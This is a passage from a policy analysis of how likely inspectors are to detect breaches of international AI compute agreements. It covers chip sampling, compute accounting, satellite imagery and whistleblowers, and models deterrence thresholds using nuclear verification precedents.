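- Bayes' rule can combine the signs that a hidden plant would give off, but it needs a prior probability that the state has such a plant. To avoid discrimination, the inspector would have to use the same prior for every state, "although this hardly reflects reality".
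- Inspectors could count past successes and failures, but there have been few known violations.
- They could estimate the chance of a miss at each of five stages of intelligence work, from planning to reporting. A 5 per cent chance at every stage adds up to a 23 per cent chance overall.

The conflict is clearest in the approach based on Bayes' rule. To make its best estimate, an inspector has to use its beliefs about a particular state, but an agency that must treat its members equally is not free to do that.

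*Formalizing Acquisition Path Analysis for the IAEA's State-Level Concept* applies the game-theoretic method to a made-up state, and *Acquisition Path Analysis Modeling Using the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (Stein, Rezniczek and colleagues, 2016) applies it to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. In *PATHFINDER*, Vincze, Mesojedec and colleagues (2026) describe the IAEA's own software for analysing paths, which starts from a standard goal for covering each path. It helps analysts set a performance target for detecting each step, then lists the least frequent and least intensive inspections that would meet the target. For hidden activities, Arno (2022), in *Performance Targets for IAEA Detection of Undeclared Nuclear Activities*, expected the targets to specify how often analysts look for signs, which avoids stating a detection probability.

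### Two American standards

The 1963 test-ban talks stalled between seven yearly visits and three. Converting visits into a detection probability, p, requires the number of suspicious tremors. If 20 tremors a year look suspicious, one of them is a secret test, and inspectors choose sites at random and always recognise a test site, seven visits give a p of 0.35 and three give 0.15. These would deter gain ratios up to 0.54 and 0.18. With only 10 suspicious tremors, the same numbers of visits would deter ratios up to 2.3 and 0.43.

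Neither government seems to have derived its number of inspections from the value of a secret test to Moscow. The American demand started at about 20 visits and fell as seismologists learned to identify more tremors from a distance. This decline is consistent with holding p roughly constant, but it doesn't explain why that p was right. Soviet leaders regarded inspections as a cover for spying and offered their three visits as a political concession.

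In 1979, the US defense secretary, Harold Brown, defended the SALT II treaty on long-range nuclear weapons using the official standard of "adequate" verification. He considered verification adequate if the United States could detect any violation large enough to threaten its security in time to respond. He also sorted the chances of detection into categories of confidence, and counted 90 per cent or more as high. This standard left out false alarms, as did the other single-number standards that O'Neill criticised.

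Brown's test concerns the harm to the United States, which is the inspector's loss from a missed violation. It reflects Soviet gains only indirectly, since a violation that threatened American security was probably also worth a lot to Moscow, and it has little to do with the violator's loss b. If a timely American response cancelled the advantage and did nothing more, the Soviet Union would have lost only what it had spent on the forbidden weapons. If the gain was ten times that amount, deterrence would have required a detection probability p of 0.91, slightly more than the minimum for Brown's highest category.

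## How likely is it that a breach of an AI compute agreement would be detected?

The IAEA can work out how many drums of plutonium to check because it knows how much plutonium a bomb needs and how well its instruments measure it. Inspectors of an AI agreement would have less information, because the computing power needed to build a given AI system keeps falling and many of the instruments they would use don't exist yet.

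### Proposed agreements

A compute agreement limits the computing power that its members use to develop AI, or requires them to declare it. The limit is usually on the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, the long computation that produces an AI model. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set limits. Aguirre would forbid runs above 10²⁷ operations and require a licence above 10²⁵, as would Miotti and colleagues. Al Ramiah and colleagues would forbid runs above 10²⁵. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, would forbid runs above 10²⁴ and monitor those above 10²².

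The AI Futures Project, a research foundation, wants to delay superintelligent AI until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). Under its Plan A, the United States and China would let each other's auditors into their data centres. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines a less restrictive agreement, under which the two countries could train models of any size but would have to declare large runs in advance and let monitors watch them. Both were still proposals at the end of 2026, and no compute agreement was in force.

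A state could break an AI compute agreement by using declared chips for a forbidden run, or by using chips it never declared. Inspectors would look for each breach in a different way.

### Forbidden work on declared chips

The idea of checking declared chips at random comes from Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). In Shavit's scheme, each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model it is working on, and the developer keeps records that show how the model was produced. Inspectors pick chips at random and ask the developer to explain the snapshots on them. A snapshot that matches no declared run is evidence of a breach.

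If a share s of the chips holds such evidence and inspectors check n of them, the detection probability is

p = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

If 1 per cent of chips hold evidence of a breach, 230 checks give a detection probability, p, of 0.90. If 0.1 per cent do, reaching the same p takes about 2,300 checks. For a given p, the number of checks needed depends only on this share, so 230 are enough whether 10,000 chips in a million hold evidence or 100 in 10,000. The IAEA's formula for drums gives almost the same answer.

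To see what share a real breach might involve, consider Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that many analysts use as a unit of computing power. It can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Suppose a state has declared a million of these chips, and a forbidden run lasts 90 days with each chip running at 40 per cent of its maximum speed.

| Size of the run (operations) | H100s needed | Share of declared chips | Checks for p = 0.50 | Checks for p = 0.90 |
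|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 320,000 | 32% | 2 | 6 |
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 3.2% | 22 | 71 |
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 0.32% | 220 | 720 |
| 10²⁴ | 320 | 0.032% | 2,200 | 7,200 |

Even 7,200 checks would cover less than 1 per cent of the declared chips, so sampling seems to need little inspection work. The calculation holds only if inspectors sample from a complete list, each chip's record survives until they arrive, and the owner can't alter it.

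Tampering is the most serious problem because it would probably affect every chip at once. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the owner has learned to falsify the records, p can't exceed 0.80, however many chips the inspectors check. The 230 checks that would otherwise give a p of 0.90 give only 0.72, and in the basic model the highest gain ratio they deter falls from 9 to 2.6.

Inspectors can also count chip time, an approach called compute accounting. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how a data centre would register its chips' activities, let inspectors verify the register, and then show that too few unaccounted-for chip-hours remain for a violation. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes 3.2 per cent of the time available on a million H100s over 90 days, so the verified register must account for nearly 97 per cent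 of that time to rule one out. To rule out a run of 10²⁴ operations, it must account for more than 99.96 per cent, which leaves very little room for idle chips, faults and poor record-keeping.

False alarms are another difficulty. If one in a thousand checks on compliant chips gives a false alarm, 230 checks have a 21 per cent chance of producing at least one, and 2,300 checks have a 90 per cent chance. An inspector looking for a breach on 0.1 per cent of chips would then get an alarm from about nine in ten compliant states. Each alarm would need a second test, such as rerunning the declared work on a computer both sides trust.

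The secure records are mostly still at the research stage. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider three technical ways to monitor known chips: security features inside the chip, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. They expect that a determined state could get round all three until there is substantial progress in research and infrastructure. Scher and Thiergart likewise say most verification methods need years of development. However, they think engineers could design and test one kind of secure add-on processor in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

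Physical access can often replace the missing technology. If a state lets inspectors in, they can already count chips and install cameras. Koopmanschap and Barten think a combination of resident inspectors, cameras, power measurements and repeated workloads would be enough for declared sites, because inspectors can require that any chips they are still unsure about be switched off, and check that they stay off. If so, p for declared chips could be close to 1, but this would require either idle chips or very intrusive visits.

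### Chips that nobody declared

Inspectors have no list of undeclared chips to sample from. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips through the supply chain, which they expect to be more reliable than searching for secret data centres. TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these processors need, and only ASML makes the required lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could track every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, and that governments could halt production if tracking failed.

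Chips sold before the agreement are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them, and think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. If these are as fast as H100s, they could complete about thirty runs of 10²⁶ operations at the same time. Most of them are probably in ordinary commercial use, so a million is only a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

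Smuggling gives some evidence of how well governments and journalists track chips today. Epoch AI's *Chip Smuggling* estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Publicly alleged cases came to about 300,000, so at the central estimate less than half of the smuggled computing power had come to public notice. This is one of the few figures that come from real violations, but it is a share of chips, not a probability of detecting a project. Intelligence agencies may also know of more cases than the public does, and a compute agreement would give inspectors access to sales records and factories that nobody enforcing export controls has had.

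Another approach is to look for data centres in satellite images. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that is visible from above. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, an automated classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones in the sample. They conclude that sites with at least 10,000 H100s are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them, and that detection becomes much harder below that size. They think a state could possibly hide a site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

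The limit of 10,000 is based on a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may do better. Inspectors would also have to tell a hidden site from legitimate ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats satellite images as one of several complementary sources of evidence.

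Spreading training over many small sites would make a search for large buildings even less effective. MIRI's draft agreement forbids such training above the limit, but MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* acknowledges that a ban isn't automatically enforceable. This is one of Scher and Thiergart's reasons for tracking chips.

### Whistleblowers and spies

A secret project also needs staff, any of whom might reveal it. Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence as further layers of verification, which states could set up without new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates intelligence gathering from human sources as feasible within a year.

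Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective at detecting violations. But Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear, because it depends on how many people know of the violation, how loyal they are and how well they can lie.

A project is more likely to be exposed when more people know about it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each person who knows has a 0.2 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. A project known to 500 people then has a 63 per cent chance of exposure within the year, and one known to 50 has a 10 per cent chance. If a government picks its staff for loyalty, or frightens them all in the same way, their decisions aren't independent and the figure for 500 people is too high.

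*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, includes most of the same measures, such as chip tracking, satellite images, monitoring of electricity use and protection for whistleblowers. Harack and colleagues think verifying international AI agreements is workable, and argue that research now could reduce its cost and the security worries it raises.

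### How soon would a covert project be found?

Inspectors need to detect a breach of an agreement within a certain time. Daley points out that a system gives no warning if it reveals a forbidden run only after the state has trained and copied the model. If inspectors have a 10 per cent chance of discovering a secret run in each month that it lasts, the probability of detection, p, is 0.27 for a three-month run, 0.47 for six months and 0.72 for a year. To raise p to 0.90 within three months, they would need a 54 per cent chance each month.

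Koopmanschap and Barten give no overall detection probability for hidden sites, and the most explicit estimates come from the AI Futures Project's work on Plan A. Its supplement, as quoted in a discussion of *Additional Research for Plan A*, considers a Chinese effort to divert chips that begins a year before the deal. It estimates that a competent effort could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power (an 80 per cent range) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The estimate covers only the diversion and does not account for the chance that the United States discovers the effort later. The AI Futures Project says its members had differing intuitions about covert programmes and remain substantially uncertain.

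Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports that the two countries could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, say about 99 per cent of AI computing power is in large data centres that states could declare. Neither percentage is the probability of detecting a breach, because a cheating state chooses which chips to hide. The remaining 1.5 per cent of 20.2 million chips is about 300,000, nine times as many as the example run of 10²⁶ operations needs.

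The project has also modelled whether a covert programme would succeed. According to a reply quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, there is about a 10 per cent chance that one would reach AI that outperforms top human experts before 2040 without being detected. The other 90 per cent includes programmes that fail undetected, so this does not mean that p is 0.90.

The estimate can still be used to work out how large a gain detection would deter. Suppose the state gains d only if the programme succeeds undetected, and loses b only if it is caught. With a 10 per cent chance of success, cheating is worthwhile if 0.10 × d is more than b times the chance of being caught. If every unsuccessful programme is caught, cheating is deterred at gain ratios (d/b) up to 9. If half of all programmes are caught and another 40 per cent fail unnoticed, the limit is 5. The project also gives about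 even odds that the deal would collapse or weaken badly before a programme got that far, and there might then be nobody left to impose the loss.

These figures depend on one group's model of AI progress and on judgements about how well the United States would carry out the plan. No compute agreement has yet produced a record of detected and undetected violations to check them against.

### Combining the layers

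Because no single method is certain to find a hidden project, most proposals combine several. If three methods each have a 0.5 chance of detecting the project and work independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, so the probability of detection, p, is 0.875. If whatever defeats one method also defeats the others, p stays at 0.5. In the basic model, the independent methods deter cheating at gain ratios up to 7, and the fully correlated ones only up to 1.

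Real layers are likely to fall in between. If there is a 50% chance that the three layers succeed or fail together, and they are otherwise independent, p is 0.69 and the highest gain ratio deterred is 2.2, so a moderate amount of correlation removes most of the benefit.

Baker and colleagues describe their six layers as largely independent. That seems reasonable for a power sensor and a whistleblower, but less so for whistleblowers, interviews and spies, since a loyal and disciplined staff would weaken all three. Sensors and data taps also monitor chips that inspectors already know about, so they help against a hidden site mainly by making it harder to move declared chips there. Effectively, fewer than six layers protect against that kind of breach.

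Extra layers also add false alarms. If each of three independent layers produces a false alarm for a compliant state 5 per cent of the time, at least one does so 14 per cent of the time. Inspectors could wait until two layers indicate a breach, but if each of the three has a 0.5 chance of detecting one, that would reduce p from 0.875 to 0.5.

### The least-watched route

Adding layers raises p only on the routes they cover. Suppose p is 0.90 for a forbidden run on declared chips and 0.50 for one on hidden chips, and a state would gain and lose the same either way. If it cheats, it will use hidden chips, so the agreement deters only states with a gain ratio below 1. The detection probability that matters for deterrence is therefore the lowest across the routes open to the state, which here is 0.50.

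Checking more declared chips would not help. If 1 per cent of them carry evidence of a breach, inspectors could cut their checks from 230 to 69 without weakening deterrence, even though p on that route would fall to 0.50. They would do better to use the saved effort to look for hidden chips.

When the gains from different routes to a breach differ, inspectors have to compare each route's detection probability with its own threshold, as in the IAEA's analysis of paths to a bomb. Suppose a state would gain four times as much as it would lose if caught by misusing its large declared data centres, but only as much as it would lose by using a small hidden one. The thresholds are 0.80 for the declared centres and 0.50 for the hidden one. Detection probabilities of 0.85 for declared chips and 0.55 for hidden chips deter both breaches, but if the probability for hidden chips falls to 0.45, the state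 will cheat with them.

Koopmanschap and Barten find that existing proposals focus more on monitored sites than on finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as the forbidden amount of computing power shrinks. But progress may be easier elsewhere, so they don't conclude that research should concentrate on that search. Closer monitoring of declared sites also reveals more of a state's secrets, a drawback to consider when choosing the target.

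### Better algorithms, smaller breaches

Better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with fewer operations. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that an agreement would therefore have to lower its limit over time to keep covering dangerous models. Chips also improve, so a smaller site can perform the same number of operations.

If the limit stays where it is, inspectors could detect every breach and still miss the development the limit was meant to prevent. Daley raises the same problem and adds that models can gain new abilities without a new training run, by using more computing power when they answer questions.

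Suppose that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given model from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵. The run in the earlier example then takes 3,200 H100s instead of 32,000. A hidden site of that size is smaller than those Koopmanschap and Barten consider mostly detectable. If inspectors lower the limit to 10²⁵ but still check only 71 of the million declared chips, p falls from 0.90 to 0.20. They would need about 720 checks to bring p back to 0.90.

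The gain from cheating may also rise, because a hidden stock of chips can produce a more capable model than before. A state with 32,000 hidden H100s that could once train a given model in 90 days could now train ten like it in the same time, or attempt a much larger one. Deterrence then requires a higher probability of detection, while the actual probability is lower.

Plan A is meant to limit this effect by allowing computing power to grow while holding back new algorithms. A defender of the plan argues in the discussion of *Additional Research for Plan A* that a covert project can pick up new algorithms from others but can't easily get more chips. Computing power at the monitored sites would then grow while the hidden stock of chips stayed small by comparison.

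To hold back algorithms, inspectors would have to detect forbidden research as well as forbidden training runs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that AI research is harder to detect than its historical counterparts, because chips and data centres are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint and researchers need relatively few chips. It suggests giving whistleblowers secure channels and interviewing staff, as inspectors can already do under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Inspectors would then depend heavily on the methods whose effectiveness Baker and colleagues call unclear.

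## What detection probability should an AI compute agreement aim for?

Daley examines a duty for the United States and China to declare large training runs. A jointly governed technical body would check compliance by comparing records of chip use with inventories of chips, and it would ask for access to a site if the evidence suggested a breach. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

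To set a detection target for this agreement, each government needs a belief about the other's gain ratio r, so it has to consider what the other would gain from a secret run and what the other would lose if inspectors found it.

### What would a secret run be worth?

The agreement allows runs of any size, so the gain d includes only what a state gets from keeping a run secret. Secrecy has little commercial value, because a company could train and sell the same model openly. A secret run would avoid the cost of monitoring, but this is probably small. Rodriguez and Cox report that the first verification hardware for Plan A might add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of a new data centre.

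The value of a secret strategic lead is much harder to judge. For the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior national security experts, none of whom were confident of predicting how AI would affect the balance of power. They list as an open question whether computing power will become a decisive resource for nations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cautiously assumes that the benefits of cheating may look very large, and plans for states that spend billions of dollars on evading verification. It does not estimate how much the lead would be worth to them.

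A state might also train in secret because it fears the other side is doing so. None of these papers quantifies that fear. The fear should shrink if the agreement works, since states declare their training runs to avoid surprising each other.

Daley thinks the agreement is plausible only if neither side expects a small, temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly. A leader that expected this would have little reason to join. A state that is behind might join anyway to slow the leader down, so a signature is weak evidence of a low gain ratio. In a related criticism of Plan A, Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the terms that would attract Beijing, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is most likely to reject.

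### What would a discovered breach cost?

The most certain part of the loss b is the end of the agreement. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) models a state that promises not to arm and a rival that watches it. If the watched state keeps its facilities closed, the worst punishment the rival can credibly threaten is a return to having no deal. The violator then loses whatever the deal was worth to it, which may not be much.

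Governments could add sanctions. Daley suggests graduated consequences, such as closer inspection or the suspension of reciprocal market access, but doesn't estimate how much harm they would do. Whether anybody would impose them is also uncertain, because the suspect in this agreement would be a great power. States already tend not to demand a challenge inspection when the suspect has a great power as its patron, according to *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, which draws on a database of 33 arms control treaties.

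Retaliation could go as far as sabotaging the forbidden run. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists what such a threat requires: clear limits that the other side can monitor, the ability and the will to act, and enough damage to change the violator's mind. According to the paper, it is unclear whether states could meet these conditions for AI. Nobody has estimated this part of b either.

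### How much do the stakes matter?

Two models with invented payoffs show how much the deterrence threshold depends on these missing estimates. Gan gives each country a value of 1 for surviving and assigns another 4 to strategic control, which the two countries share equally unless one gets ahead without a response from the other. The risk of a catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Advancing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8 and pausing lowers it by 0.2. These values give the threshold of 0.32 mentioned earlier, but Gan says there is no evidence to guide the values of survival and control.

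The next table applies Gan's formulas to other values of control. The last column is for a rival that sees no risk of catastrophe in any of the three cases.

| Value of strategic control | Threshold with Gan's catastrophe risks | Threshold if the rival sees no such risk |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

With Gan's risks, the threshold never rises above 0.70, however much the rival wants control, because a discovered breach restarts a dangerous race that threatens what the rival hopes to win. A rival that sees no danger in the race loses only the extra cost of racing if caught, so deterring it takes a much higher probability of detection. A government's opinion about AI risk is therefore part of its type, and may matter as much as its ambition.

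Aarne and Petrie (2025) reach a similar result in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, which studies tamper-resistant processors that would report on how an AI chip is used. In their model, cooperation is worth 1 to each side, winning an AI race is worth 1.5, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. With a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, neither side cheats if cheating first would give it less than a 74 per cent chance of winning.

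They expect quick detection to bring that chance close to 50 per cent. If we also assume that an undetected cheat is certain to win, their condition requires a detection probability p above 0.52. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, p has to exceed 0.89. Above about 2.2, even an equal race is better than cooperation, so even certain detection would not deter cheating.

Aarne and Petrie consider 1.5 a reasonable value for winning, but say it would be between 2 and 10 if states valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their size. A higher risk of catastrophe offsets the effect of a higher value. If winning is worth 2 and the risk is 33 per cent, the required detection probability p is back to about 0.51.

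Both models concern agreements that restrain development. If an agreement only requires parties to declare their runs, a party probably has less to gain by cheating, because the same run would be legal if declared, but it also has less to lose if the agreement ends.

### Why would two governments ask for different targets?

Suppose both governments think the other's gain ratio is as likely to be above 1 as below it, and both accept a 5 per cent risk that the other is undeterred. They differ only about extreme cases: the first holds the exponential belief described earlier, and the second holds the log-normal belief with a σ of 1.5. By the quantile rule, the first government demands a p of 0.81 and the second demands 0.92.

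The duties are mutual, so a government that insists on a detection probability of 0.92 has to let the other side watch it just as closely. If each government accepts what is in fact a 5 per cent risk that the other will cheat, and the two risks are independent, there is nearly a 10 per cent chance that at least one of them will cheat.

If both governments halved their median estimate of the gain ratio to 0.5, the first would demand a detection probability of 0.68 and the second 0.86, a wider gap than before. Evidence that rules out extreme gains would narrow the gap. If both became convinced that the gain ratio could not exceed 9, the second government's demand would fall to 0.86, while the first's would stay at about 0.81.

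Research on how long a secret lead would last could provide such evidence. If developers can match each other's advances within months, a single hidden run is unlikely to bring a lasting monopoly. Pruet and colleagues list further questions that AI companies could help answer, including how much computing power the most important capabilities need and how quickly those capabilities spread. A penalty agreed in advance would also narrow the gap by limiting how small b could be.

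Joint tests of monitoring equipment would show what p an agreement can achieve, but would be of little help in working out what p the governments need. Daley gives the example of the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods for monitoring a ban on nuclear tests.

### How soon must detection come?

Detection deters cheating only if it comes before the cheater benefits from the breach. The table shows the monthly chance of detection that inspectors need to reach a given overall probability p by that deadline, if detection in each month is independent of the other months.

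| Time until the breach pays off | p = 0.81 | p = 0.90 | p = 0.92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 42.5% | 53.6% | 56.9% |
| 6 months | 24.2% | 31.9% | 34.4% |
| 12 months | 12.9% | 17.5% | 19.0% |
| 10 years | 1.4% | 1.9% | 2.1% |

The deadline matters more than the choice between a target of 0.81 and one of 0.92. Shortening the deadline from twelve months to three roughly triples the required monthly chance of detection, while choosing the higher target raises it by less than half. A 90-day training run, like the ones in the earlier examples, belongs in the first row if the finished model is valuable at once, or further down if the state needs more time to turn the model into a military or economic advantage.

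Governments also need time to act, so Gan subtracts the time it takes to restart development from the time available for detection. If a response takes two months, a twelve-month deadline leaves ten months for detection, and a p of 0.90 requires a monthly detection chance of about 21 per cent. A three-month deadline leaves only one month, so inspectors would need a 90 per cent chance of detection in that month.

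The time available also depends on how close the rivals are. If the lagging country in Gan's main example had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

The deadline is far longer in Astral Codex Ten's account of Plan A, which reports a calculation that a state training AI on the hidden 1.5 per cent of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Inspectors could then reach a p of 0.90 with a monthly chance of detection of only 1.9 per cent. But they would have to maintain that chance as the technology changed, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI capabilities to change on cycles of 6 to 24 months.

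Inspectors also have time to work in Coe and Vaynman's model, because the state may have to try for many periods before its secret programme succeeds. Suppose the state's gain ratio is 9, inspectors can detect only attempts that have not yet succeeded, and the cost of trying is negligible. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, the formula implies that inspectors need a detection probability of 47 per cent per period. If the chance of success is 2 per cent, they need only 18 per cent. In both cases, inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of catching the state before it succeeds, the same p as in the basic model.

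These calculations assume that every month gives inspectors a fresh chance to detect cheating. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), which studies whether power measurements can reveal training that an operator is trying to conceal, finds that this is usually but not always true. In one test, the operator varied its workload to disguise 200 runs. For 25 of them, the evidence did not build up on average, so one of the detection methods would not have flagged them however long it ran. A state that knew which runs these were would choose runs like them, and extra months of power measurements would then add little to p.

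### What if detection cannot reach the target?

Suppose inspectors can reach a detection probability of only 0.75, which deters gain-to-loss ratios up to 3. If the rival's ratio is 9, the governments have to bring it down to 3. They can triple the loss, cut the gain by two thirds, or double the loss and cut the gain by one third.

Tripling the loss is difficult if the end of the agreement is most of the punishment, because the governments would have to make the agreement itself more valuable to both sides. Gan considers an agreement in which each country verifies that the other is doing a matching amount of safety research. This makes cooperation more valuable and cheating less tempting, so Gan's example agreement can last 25.5 months instead of 18.9. Plan A would also place each side's newest computers within the other side's reach, so a state that broke the deal would risk its own advantage.

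Lower limits on chips reduce what a secret project can achieve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would limit runs to 10²⁴ operations and ban groups of more than 16 H100s outside monitored sites. At 40 per cent of their maximum speed, 16 H100s would need about five years for a run of that size. Over five years, inspectors could reach a p of 0.90 with a 3.8 per cent chance of detection each month, compared with 54 per cent for a three-month run.

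A state could evade this by linking twenty such groups, which could finish the run in 90 days. Small sites are also harder to find, though Koopmanschap and Barten note that a lower limit does not by itself weaken the tracking of individual chips. Suppose a lower limit halves the gain of a rival whose ratio was 4, so the threshold falls from 0.80 to 0.67. The lower limit helps if p falls from 0.75 to 0.70, because it now deters the rival. If p falls to 0.60, the rival will still cheat, and inspectors will catch it less often.

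A faster response lowers the detection probability p needed to deter cheating, because a rival that is caught keeps less of its gain. Suppose a rival would gain 6 from an undetected run and lose 4 to sanctions if inspectors caught it. If the response comes so late that the rival keeps half its gain, being caught leaves it with a net loss of 1, and deterrence requires a p of 0.86. If the response comes early enough to deny it the whole gain, the net loss is 4, and a p of 0.60 is enough.

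Mutual visibility helps deter a rival that would cheat out of fear. In the example with a ratio of 9, if two thirds of the gain from cheating came from fear that the other side was training in secret, convincing evidence that it was complying would reduce the ratio to 3.

### What does more inspection cost?

The most serious drawback of a higher p is that inspectors learn secrets. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state without a deal keeps its facilities closed even when everybody knows that it is arming, because opening them would weaken it in a conflict and its rival would take advantage of that.

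A deal that opens the facilities therefore has to make inspectors likely enough to catch a violation, and the watching state must prefer keeping the deal to exploiting what its inspectors have seen. Better access makes detection more likely, but it can also reveal enough that the watching state would rather exploit the information than keep the deal.

Daley applies this to AI, where monitors who check a training run might learn how fast a state can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites work for the military. Better analysis makes the problem worse, because a rival can store harmless-looking records and learn more from them later. Daley describes a cycle in which a state that fears spying restricts access, the restrictions increase doubt about its compliance, and opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more intrusive inspection.

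Daley's remedy is to separate evidence of compliance from everything else at the sites, and to let the inspected state check what the monitors collected and kept. Researchers have shown a way to measure and reduce leaks of that other information in six limited tasks. No one yet knows whether it would work across a whole agreement, against a hostile government.

In Gan's model, neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains from the agreement. The model counts only the resources spent on monitoring, not the secrets revealed. In Gan's main example, this limit allows a p of at most 0.49 over the first twelve months. Reaching 0.90 would require the cost of monitoring to fall by about 71 per cent. The amounts are invented, but they show how a target well above the deterrence threshold can leave two governments with no agreement they would both sign.

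False alarms also limit how high p can be. If each monthly review has a 2 per cent chance of a false alarm, a compliant state has a 70 per cent chance of facing at least one false accusation in five years.

The working draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if inspectors treated every technical fault as a deliberate violation. But if they excused every anomaly as a fault, a cheat could pass off violations as faults. The draft proposes that both sides agree in advance on a series of steps for investigating an anomaly. Each step would reveal more information, and the last would attribute the anomaly to error or malice.

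Frequent false alarms can also weaken deterrence directly. Suppose a rival's only loss from being caught is the end of the agreement. If it expects a 30 per cent chance that false alarms will end the agreement whatever it does, it has 30 per cent less to lose from being caught. A gain ratio of 3 then becomes 4.3, and the threshold rises from 0.75 to 0.81.

### Does any proposal state a target?

None of these proposals sets a target for the probability of detecting a breach. Scher and colleagues give exact limits for operations and chips, but say only that the parties must be able to verify compliance "to their satisfaction". *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* says that evasion should ideally be either very likely to be caught or too small to matter, and asks readers what size would matter. Daley asks how large a run inspectors must be able to detect, with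 what probability and how quickly, but leaves the answers to political negotiation.

Plan A's percentages are shares of chips, and the thresholds from Gan and from Aarne and Petrie are based on illustrative payoffs. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) uses the IAEA's detection probability of about 90 per cent to calibrate a model of how AI affects the search for secret nuclear programmes. An AI agreement could use the same figure, but the IAEA chose it for nuclear material, without estimating what any state would gain from a bomb.

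### Near-certain or moderate?

The argument for requiring near-certain detection starts from the damage a missed breach could do. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction unacceptable, and point out that governments take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. If the damage is that large, even a small chance of facing a rival with much to gain from cheating justifies a high p. Nobody can rule out such a rival while the value of a strategic lead is unknown.

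The nuclear record gives this side some support. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) finds that the strongest verification systems have had no known major failures and detected the few serious violations that states are known to have attempted. Weaker systems that focused on declared sites repeatedly missed undeclared ones. But a few successes are weak evidence that p is close to 1. If there were three attempts and p was only 0.5, inspectors would still catch all three one time in eight. Any violations they missed may also never have come to light.

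Supporters of a moderate standard can answer that deterrence requires much less than certain detection. The main example in Gan requires a detection probability p of 0.32, and the one in Aarne and Petrie requires about 0.52. Rodriguez and Cox report that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the projects under inspection. The planners in Plan A estimate that a covert project would have a low chance of success and conclude that it would not be worth trying, according to a passage a reader quotes on the AI Futures Project's blog.

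The reader objects that slowing the United States down could be a goal in itself, so China might gain from signing and cheating even if the secret project failed. That is a fair criticism of using only the project's chance of success. But the delay comes from signing, and would benefit China whether or not it cheated. It would count towards b, because China would lose that benefit if inspectors exposed the project and the race resumed.

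A better argument for a strict standard is that the low thresholds depend on optimistic payoffs. Aarne and Petrie's threshold rises from 0.52 to 0.89 when winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5. Supporters of a moderate standard can reply that a strict one may prevent any agreement. During the test-ban talks, as Daley recounts, opponents of a ban pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but its practical value depended on uncertain assumptions, and opponents insisted that any remaining possibility of cheating should rule out a ban.

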